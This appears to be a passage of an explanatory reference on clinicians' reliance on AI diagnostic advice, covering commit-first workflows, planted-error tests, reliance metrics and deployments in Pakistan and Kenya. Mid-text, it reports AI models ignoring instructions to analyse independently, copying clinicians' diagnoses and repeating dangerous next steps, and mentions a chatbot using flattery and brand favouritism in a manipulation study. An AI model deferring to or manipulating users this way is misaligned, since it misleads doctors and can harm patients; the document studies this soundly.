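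The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (interval 1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. One likely reason is that the AI scored higher than the physicians did alone, so physicians who stayed close to its answer tended to do better. For the same reason, forcing loses its advantage in the formula as the AI becomes more accurate.

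The result is a serious objection to using a commit-first step everywhere, but it provides little evidence about overreliance. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial could not test how each group responded to a convincing mistake. The groups also differed in more than the order of answers, since the comparison of the two analyses appeared automatically in the clinician-first group but was optional in the AI-first group.

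Some of the clinician-first group's improvement from 75% to 82% may have come from looking at the case a second time. The trial had no group that reviewed its answers without the AI, so it cannot separate this effect from the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 brought no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and attribute their better result to the design of the workflow. Practice with chatbots may also have contributed, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in Everett and colleagues' trial.

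The clinician-first workflow made it possible to measure how physicians' answers changed after they saw the AI's analysis. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13. The AI-first workflow doesn't allow this comparison, because physicians in that group didn't record their own answers before seeing the analysis.

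The extra step also took time. Clinician-first cases lasted 688 seconds on average and AI-first cases 631, but the difference was not significant. Six physicians in the clinician-first group did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. When they were excluded, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would be about half an hour of extra work.

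A smaller study, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), compared two workflows. In one, five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. In the other, doctors had the AI's help while they were reasoning. Accuracy improved substantially in both. But the specialists who answered first sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, so recording a diagnosis first makes overreliance visible but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

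### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the AI's is supposed to produce two independent opinions, but the AI's opinion is independent only if the software also hides the doctor's diagnosis from it. In many chatbot workflows, the doctor pastes the case and a proposed diagnosis into the same message, which may shift the AI's answer toward the doctor's.

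Everett and colleagues looked for this drift in a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of the clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. The recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of clinician-first cases and 24% of AI-first cases. The AI did not always follow its instructions to disregard the physician's answers.

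The comparison is rough because it covers only 29 cases in each group and different physicians wrote the answers. The physicians in the AI-first group had seen the AI's list before writing their own, which should have increased the overlap in their group. That makes the gap harder to explain as just a difference between physicians.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran a more controlled test by giving AI models the same cases with and without a clinician's reasoning. They used 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models, and told the models to do their own analysis each time.

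The models listed at least three of the expert clinician's diagnoses in 65.8% of simulations when working alone and in 93.5% after seeing the expert's reasoning. In a further test on the cases from Everett's trial, GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 8.3% of simulations without the clinician's reasoning and in 79.4% with it.

Whether this helps depends on the clinician. Good reasoning raised the share of the models' answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. Misleading reasoning, which left out the correct diagnosis, lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected.

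The misleading reasoning also contained next steps that could harm a patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that expert raters put in the most severe category, which covers potentially fatal harm. Gemini 3 Pro on the high setting repeated 11.1%. The drift in Everett's trial may therefore be much weaker with some newer models, but a hospital would have to test the model it uses.

If an AI copies the doctor, their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose that a shadow is either cancer or not, and that the doctor and the AI are each right in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% if the AI always copies the doctor.

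If the AI copied the doctor's answer in half of all cases and judged the rest independently, the two would agree in 84% of cases instead of 68%. But the doctor would have less reason to trust that agreement, because their shared answer would be right only 86% of the time when they did agree. The AI would also contradict a mistaken doctor half as often, in 8% of cases instead of 16%.

If the AI copies the doctor's first answer, comparing that answer with the doctor's final one can also mislead. When both answers and the AI's are "lung cancer", the AI appears to have confirmed the doctor's diagnosis, but it might have answered "old scar" if it had seen only the X-ray. The doctor could then appear to use the tool well simply because it never disagreed.

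Software can keep the doctor's diagnosis from influencing the AI's by running the AI on the case alone and saving its answer before giving it the doctor's diagnosis. An image-reading tool that receives only the X-ray already works this way. A chatbot could then give another opinion that takes the doctor's reasoning into account, as long as the software kept the two AI answers separate.

Lopez and colleagues also tested remedies for systems that do show the clinician's reasoning to the AI. Telling the models that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy they had lost to misleading input and preserved the benefit of good input. The researchers also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged across models, this cut the repetition of the most dangerous steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Both methods reduce copying, but withholding the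 clinician's answer from the AI prevents it.

### Null results and comparisons of forcing designs

Forcing functions do not always reduce overreliance. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) studied 373 participants' decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, using biased AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three forcing interventions reduced the effect of that bias. The failure was particularly clear among people low in need for cognition.

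One possible explanation is that people's own judgements leaned the same way as the AI's. Someone who already expects a certain kind of patient to be violent will write down a biased judgement first, and the AI's matching answer will then appear to confirm it. In the meal experiment, by contrast, the AI's errors were unrelated to the participants' prejudices.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from forcing in their own experiment either. They built software that monitors conversations with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. The 150 participants, who were not clinicians, planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics.

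Participants without any help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm from the writing.

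The researchers suggest, but did not test, that making people explain themselves can lead them to justify a choice they have already made. Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first largely avoids this, because the doctor has not yet seen an AI answer to defend.

The content of the required question can matter more than the number of questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained planted errors: a missing step, a wrong step, or several irrelevant steps. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions.

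| Condition | What participants had to do before their final assessment |
|---|---|
| Control | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | Pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it |
| What if | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing the mental effort participants reported. Adding the what-if question did not improve the result and may have worsened it. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a hospital that chose between prompts by surveying its doctors could pick the less effective one.

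For the chest X-ray, a question about assumptions might be "What would have to be true for this to be cancer?" A doctor might answer that the shadow must be new, and then look for an older X-ray, which would be a useful check on the AI's suggestion. But the participants in the experiment were reviewing writing plans, and no clinical trial has yet established that doctors would respond the same way.

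Partial explanations have worked less well. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested them with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone received an AI's suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

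This seems to conflict with the meal experiment, in which people followed most wrong suggestions even though each came with an explanation. The results may differ because some explanations make the answer easier to check than others. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Adding up the lengths along a marked path is easy, but a doctor told that a shadow has "irregular edges" must still judge whether it does, which may be nearly as hard as making the diagnosis.

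Two projects on related designs for diagnosis have no results yet. Farahmandazad and Yoo (2026), in *From Confidence to Checking*, propose an experiment on how explanations and forcing functions affect clinicians who disagree with an AI. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, are testing competing diagnoses with medical students and clinicians. In one version, one system gives two diagnoses with arguments for each. In the other, two systems each give a different diagnosis with arguments for it.

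Choosing between two diagnoses should be harder to do without thinking than clicking "accept", though a doctor could still pick whichever comes first. The method also works only if one of the two diagnoses is right. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their design. Every participant uses an ordinary AI tool for the first five cases and sees competing diagnoses in the last five, so any improvement in the second half may be due to practice.

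## Measuring reliance with planted errors

A test of reliance has to record the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice, the clinician's final answer and the correct diagnosis for each case. A commit-first step records the first answer. Researchers use cases whose correct diagnosis they already know, and they plant errors in the advice because a good tool makes too few of its own to study.

If clinicians can choose whether to look at the advice, the test should also record whether they did, because a doctor who never opened a wrong suggestion should not be counted as having resisted it.

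### A worked example

Suppose a doctor reads 100 chest X-rays with an AI tool that gives wrong advice on 20 of them. The doctor's first answer was right in 12 of those 20 cases, but in five of the 12 the doctor switched to the AI's answer. The overreliance rate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. In another 25 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. The doctor kept the wrong answer in five of these, so the underreliance rate is 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

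| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | The doctor correctly resisted the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | The doctor correctly followed the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 | They agreed from the start |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | They agreed on the same wrong answer |

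These rates are adapted from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which counts successes instead of failures. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that a person keeps when the AI is wrong, here 7 ÷ 12, or 58%. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects when the AI is right, here 20 ÷ 25, or 80%.

Both measures leave out the 63 cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason as Schemmer and colleagues: when the two answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

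Many studies use a broader measure that ignores the first answer and counts every wrong suggestion the person ends up accepting. By that measure, the doctor accepted 13 of 20 wrong suggestions (65%) and rejected 5 of 80 right ones (6%). Overreliance is half again as high as under the narrower measure, and underreliance is less than a third as high, for the same doctor and cases. A hospital that compares its own figure with a published one therefore has to check the denominator of each.

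The narrower measure better isolates the AI's influence, since the doctor would have made the eight shared errors anyway. But it can miss some harm, because a doctor with doubts about a first answer might have ordered another scan if the AI had not agreed with it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found no consensus among 22 experiments on which approach to use. Ten used the broader approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third, which classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Thirteen experiments reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance.

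Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows why both are necessary. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Without explanations, participants kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected only 30% of their wrong answers when it was right. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the share of wrong answers corrected to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and did not significantly change the share of right answers kept. Measuring overreliance alone would have missed the participants' main weakness, which was rejecting correct advice, and the only sign of improvement.

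Diagnosis is harder to score because it usually has more than two possible answers. A doctor might correctly diagnose pneumonia, see the AI wrongly suggest cancer, and then settle on tuberculosis. Schemmer and colleagues' formula would count this as a failure of self-reliance, even though the doctor never accepted the AI's answer. The software should therefore save each diagnosis, not only whether it was right.

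### The same override rate from two different doctors

Hospitals often have only the override rate. Two more hypothetical doctors, A and B, read the same 100 X-rays and start with the same answers as the doctor in the worked example. Each overrides the AI 10 times, but A rejects only wrong advice and B rejects only right advice.

| | Worked example | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12% | 10% | 10% |
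| Overreliance | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Underreliance | 5 of 25 (20%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 82 | 90 | 70 |

Someone reading only a log of overrides would not be able to tell doctor A from doctor B, even though B's patients receive three times as many wrong diagnoses. Doctor B would have done better by accepting every AI suggestion, since the AI alone is right 80 times.

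Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to describe this difference. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

*reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer)*

They then compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and always picks the one more likely to be right. A person over-relies if their level is higher than the ideal and under-relies if it is lower.

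The doctor in the worked example disagreed with the AI in 37 cases and followed it in 25 of them. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell which answer was right would also have followed it in 25, so by Guo and colleagues' definition, this doctor relies on the AI exactly as much as they should. But the doctor followed wrong advice in five cases and rejected right advice in five others, which is 42% overreliance and 20% underreliance by Schemmer and colleagues' measures.

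Guo and colleagues separate reliance loss from discrimination loss. Reliance loss is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is measured by how much worse an ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The rest of the person's shortfall from ideal performance is discrimination loss.

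In the example, the ideal decision-maker gets 92 cases right, because only the eight shared errors cannot be corrected. Doctors A and B each followed the AI in 27 of the 37 disagreements, two more than the ideal, so neither could get more than 90 cases right.

| Diagnoses lost, compared with the ideal 92 | Worked example | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Discrimination loss | 10 | 0 | 20 |

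Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the most that a person and an AI could gain by working together. In the worked example, that maximum is 12 diagnoses (92 minus the AI's 80), and the doctor gains two of them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Seeing an AI's accuracy figures may be enough for people who misjudge how accurate it is, but people who know its accuracy and don't put in the effort to judge each case may need something else, such as cognitive forcing functions, which are among the remedies Guo and colleagues suggest. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, had suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and most of the loss in performance came from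 following it on the wrong questions.

This method also treats some overreliance as reasonable. If an AI is right 95% of the time and nothing in the case suggests an error, following it is the best decision available, even when it turns out to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' measure counts that as overreliance because it judges the decision in hindsight. The difficulty is working out what an ideal decision-maker could have known. The figure of 92 is based on the assumption that every disagreement contained enough evidence to settle it, which is unlikely with faint shadows on X-rays. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark of this kind as an upper limit, so the discrimination losses in the table are upper limits too.

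### Doctors facing a model's own errors

A test can use the AI's own errors instead of planted ones if the AI makes enough of them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applied Schemmer and colleagues' measures to 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

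The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's right answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64.3%), and kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong (64.6%).

Only those 48 of the 736 decisions could reveal overreliance. That is about one per physician, enough for a rough estimate for the group (95% confidence interval, 51.0% to 78.4%) but not for any individual.

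The physicians abandoned 23 right answers, but wrong advice accounts for only 17. CORA must have agreed with the physicians in the other six. Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude such cases, which may reflect second thoughts or slips instead of reliance.

Whether the wrong advice looked well supported seemed to matter most. Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source backed CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The causation may partly run the other way, since physicians who already found the answer convincing may have judged the sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the sources separately from the answer, but could not make sure that they did.

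Researchers who plant errors need to consider how realistic those errors are. A wrong diagnosis might mislead very few doctors if it comes with no supporting evidence, but most of them if it comes with a plausible citation. The measured overreliance rate would then depend as much on the planted errors as on the doctors.

### Two trials in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences have run two randomised trials with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first, run between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how chatbots work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

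Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. The researchers put the cases in random order so that participants would not notice a pattern.

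Three reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

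These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in the flawed cases would be twice as large, about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the second group probably never saw the errors, and the effect on those who did was presumably even larger.

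The trial is strong evidence that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to wrong advice. It doesn't give an overreliance rate like the 42% in the worked example, because physicians did not record a diagnosis before consulting the chatbot. But because random assignment made the two groups similar, the researchers could attribute the difference in scores to the planted errors without asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis first and thereby changing how they used the advice. The comparison gives only a group average, so the researchers can't identify which physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

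The comparison also combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of good advice, because in the three flawed cases one group had wrong advice and the other had good advice. Suppose physicians would score 75% alone, 90% with good advice and 60% with wrong advice. The groups would differ by 30 points, but only 15 of those would be harm from the wrong advice. The other 15 would be the benefit of good advice, which one group did not get. A physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would still have scored lower, on average, than one who received good advice. Separating the two effects would require a third group without AI.

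*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. They again worked through six cases with optional chatbot advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone, and half saw them with two additional cues.

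One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The other gave a numerical rating of the particular recommendation and a coloured light. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the software set the light by averaging confidence ratings of the recommendation from three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1).

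| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is consistent with anything from a trivial benefit to a large one.

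The cues were a nudge that physicians could ignore, rather than a forcing function. Nobody had to click on the light, explain a decision or enter a diagnosis before continuing. The result therefore isn't evidence for forced steps. If anything, it supports cues as an alternative, since a light takes almost no time to read.

A red light is in effect a second opinion, so it gives physicians a clue about which suggestions are wrong, whereas a confirmation box that appears with every suggestion does not. Physicians may have scored higher because they thought harder or because the light pointed to the errors. The trial tested the light and the accuracy figure together, so its results also don't show whether the figure contributed anything.

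Planted errors may make this kind of remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers altered the recommendations themselves, so other AI models had a good chance of detecting the errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, similar models may make the same one, and the light may turn green. A test using ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how often that happens.

### Planted threats in airport X-ray images

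Both trials took place in test sessions, where no patient was at risk. Airport security, by contrast, plants test items during real work, using a method called threat image projection. While a screener examines passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Some systems instead show a stored image of a whole bag that is not in the airport.

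The screener is supposed to report the threat as usual. The screener then sees a message that the item was fictional or, if they let the bag through, that they missed one. Either way, they can then look at the real bag without the added picture, in case it contains a real threat. The software records each hit and miss.

Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work a whole career without seeing one, so planted items give screeners a reason to keep looking. They also give screeners practice with feedback in seconds, and let managers estimate how often screeners miss threats.

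A screener who reported every bag would find every planted threat, so managers also need to know how often screeners stop harmless bags. Tracking both corresponds to measuring clinicians' underreliance along with their overreliance.

Threat image projection also tests something simpler than reliance on AI, namely whether a screener sees a planted threat. A hospital version would plant advice about a patient and test whether the doctor believes it.

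### What a hospital version would need

The first requirement is that no patient is harmed. An airport can hold a bag for another minute with little harm, but if a hospital planted "lung cancer" on a real patient's X-ray, the doctor might tell the patient or order a biopsy before the software revealed the test. Replacing a correct warning with "no abnormality" would be worse, because a doctor who trusted the false result might send a patient with cancer home.

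A safer method copies the airport systems that show screeners a stored image of a whole bag. The hospital could add old X-rays to a radiologist's list under invented names, with the AI's advice altered, so that no current patient would depend on the answer. It would choose cases in which a biopsy or later scans had settled the diagnosis. It could also remove the AI's mark from a tumour to test whether the radiologist still notices it, without depriving anyone of a warning.

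Test cases with invented patients would suit doctors who read images or tissue samples away from the patient. They would not work in the emergency department example at the start of this reference, where the doctor has met the patient whose X-ray is on the screen. Even in radiology, the software would have to keep invented patients out of real records, bills and statistics, and stop the radiologist from phoning a ward about one. Reading the test cases also takes time away from real patients, so a hospital would have to suspend the tests when the department was overstretched.

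The software should disclose each test as soon as the doctor has given a final answer. Prompt disclosure lets the doctor learn from the case and limits the damage if a planted suggestion reaches a real patient. As in airports, people who know about planted items may assume that anything strange is a test. A doctor might then dismiss a surprising but correct suggestion as a planted error, so a test meant to measure overreliance would cause underreliance. Disclosing every test, with a firm rule to treat each case as real until then, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

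Doctors should know in advance that the hospital plants errors, even if they do not know when. Secret tests would damage trust in the software and in managers once someone discovered them. An ethics committee would also need to decide who sees individual results, and it should consider how many cases each result is based on. In the worked example, the overreliance rate of 42% is based on 12 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 68%. It would be unfair to discipline a doctor based on such an imprecise estimate.

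To measure a rate near 42% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital would need about 94 cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. If doctors are right at first in 60% of the cases with wrong advice, as in the example, the hospital would need about 157 wrong suggestions. The number of X-rays this takes depends on how often the advice is wrong.

| Share of advice that is wrong | X-rays needed | Working days for one doctor reading 20 a day | Working days for 50 doctors |
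|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 780 | 39 | Under 1 |
| 2% | About 7,800 | 390 | 8 |

At a realistic error rate, a hospital could estimate overreliance for a large department in a couple of weeks but would need more than a year and a half to estimate it for one doctor. The department's estimate would take somewhat longer than the table shows, because cases read by the same doctor are not fully independent. Throughout that time, all the doctors would have to enter a first diagnosis on every X-ray, or they could easily recognise the planted cases.

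### Whether test results apply to practice

Most experiments avoid such long tests by making errors far more common than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Both trials by Qazi and colleagues (groups with errors) | 50% | Planted |
| Hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 50% | The AI's own, chosen deliberately |
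| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | Planted |
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 25% | Simulated AI |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | About 12% | The AI's own |

The mammogram figure comes from Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), which notes wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong. The dermatology figure follows from CORA's results on the 192 questions that three physicians rated.

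Frequent errors probably make people more suspicious. A physician who has caught two mistakes in the first three cases will read the fourth recommendation more carefully, whereas one whose tool has been right for a month may become complacent. If so, experiments with frequent planted errors underestimate overreliance in practice. They may also overestimate underreliance, since people who have just seen several errors have good reason to doubt correct advice too.

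Other features of experiments could push the results in the opposite direction. Participants have no real patient to worry about and will not have to answer for a missed cancer, so they may accept advice they would question at work. In a written case, someone else has already decided which facts matter, whereas a doctor in a clinic can ask another question or notice that the patient looks much sicker than the AI's diagnosis implies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of chatbot support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of consultations that unfold as the doctor talks to the patient.

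The participants may also differ from clinicians. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and in seven the AI was simulated. Such experiments are useful for comparing designs but provide little basis for predicting how often radiologists will accept a false diagnosis of cancer.

The test can also change the behaviour it measures. People are less likely to agree with the AI if they have to commit to a diagnosis first, and they tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. A hospital could estimate the effect of committing first by using the method of the first Pakistani trial. It would randomly assign doctors to enter a first diagnosis or not, give both groups the same stored cases with the same planted errors, and compare their final answers.

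Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. A hospital could check whether planted errors predict how doctors behave outside a test by following the same doctors afterwards. Once biopsies and later scans showed which of the AI's real suggestions were wrong, the hospital could see whether the doctors who accepted the most planted errors had also accepted the most real ones. If they had not, their test scores would be a poor guide to who needs help, even if the hospital had measured them precisely.

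## A required acknowledgement in live use: AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and often has no specialist to consult. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, Penda's decision support tool, AI Consult, sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model and displays the model's comments. For the most serious warnings, the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing. Two large studies have tested this required acknowledgement with real patients, which was not possible in the experiments that used planted errors.

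### The first version waited for a click

When Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Any advice given only on request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask.

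In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button to ask for advice. The advice led to no change in the notes in 62% of these visits. In 362 visits, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

Harmful advice was rarer, but clinicians seemed more likely to follow it. The reviewers found it in 115 responses, and the final notes wholly or partly reflected 67 of these (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of beneficial advice, by the researchers' count. But the 58% may exaggerate overreliance. The researchers audited the responses flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down.

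### Designing against alert fatigue

Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, runs without a request and gives each response a colour.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can click to read the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

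After acknowledging a red pop-up, the clinician can change the record or leave it as it is. It is therefore a soft stop.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda tried to keep the pop-ups from becoming a nuisance. One problem was when to call the model. Penda first called it when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda settled on calling the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another part of the record.

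The required acknowledgement caused a loop in testing. A clinician might be halfway through the clinical notes when a red pop-up appeared about the previous field. Clicking the pop-up to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes, so the software sent the unfinished notes to the model, which could return another red alert because they were incomplete. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that the acknowledgement no longer triggered a call to the model.

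Penda set the threshold for red by giving the model written instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. It was reasonable to ask for the missing details, but recording them all would have required far longer notes than the clinics normally kept, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

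Even so, at the start of the 2025 study, the model's first response in at least one category was red in about 45% of visits. These red alerts were still more informative than most drug alerts. Physicians later found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

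### The "left in red" rate

Penda needed to know whether clinicians acted on red alerts, which an acknowledgement could not tell it. After a clinician changes the record, the model reviews it again, and the colour usually improves if the change has dealt with the problem. Penda therefore tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert:

*left-in-red rate = visits in which the last response in any category was red ÷ all visits*

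Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool, because the software also ran the model on their records but hid the responses. This gave it an estimate of how often problems would remain if nobody saw the alerts.

At first, the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups. This was partly because responses had slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once, and red alerts did not always appear. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when advice was of little use. Others may have dismissed the alerts unread, or read them and disagreed. The rate alone could not distinguish between these causes.

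Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had the tool. The model had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could determine whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements. A recorded click would at least have shown that a pop-up had appeared.

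Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and which tenth of their peers they fell into, and many were surprised by how they compared. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

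The coaching probably helped, but Penda did not test it separately from the faster software. The coaching did not work for everyone. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, while the rate at the 90th percentile rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians around the 90th percentile had generally disengaged.

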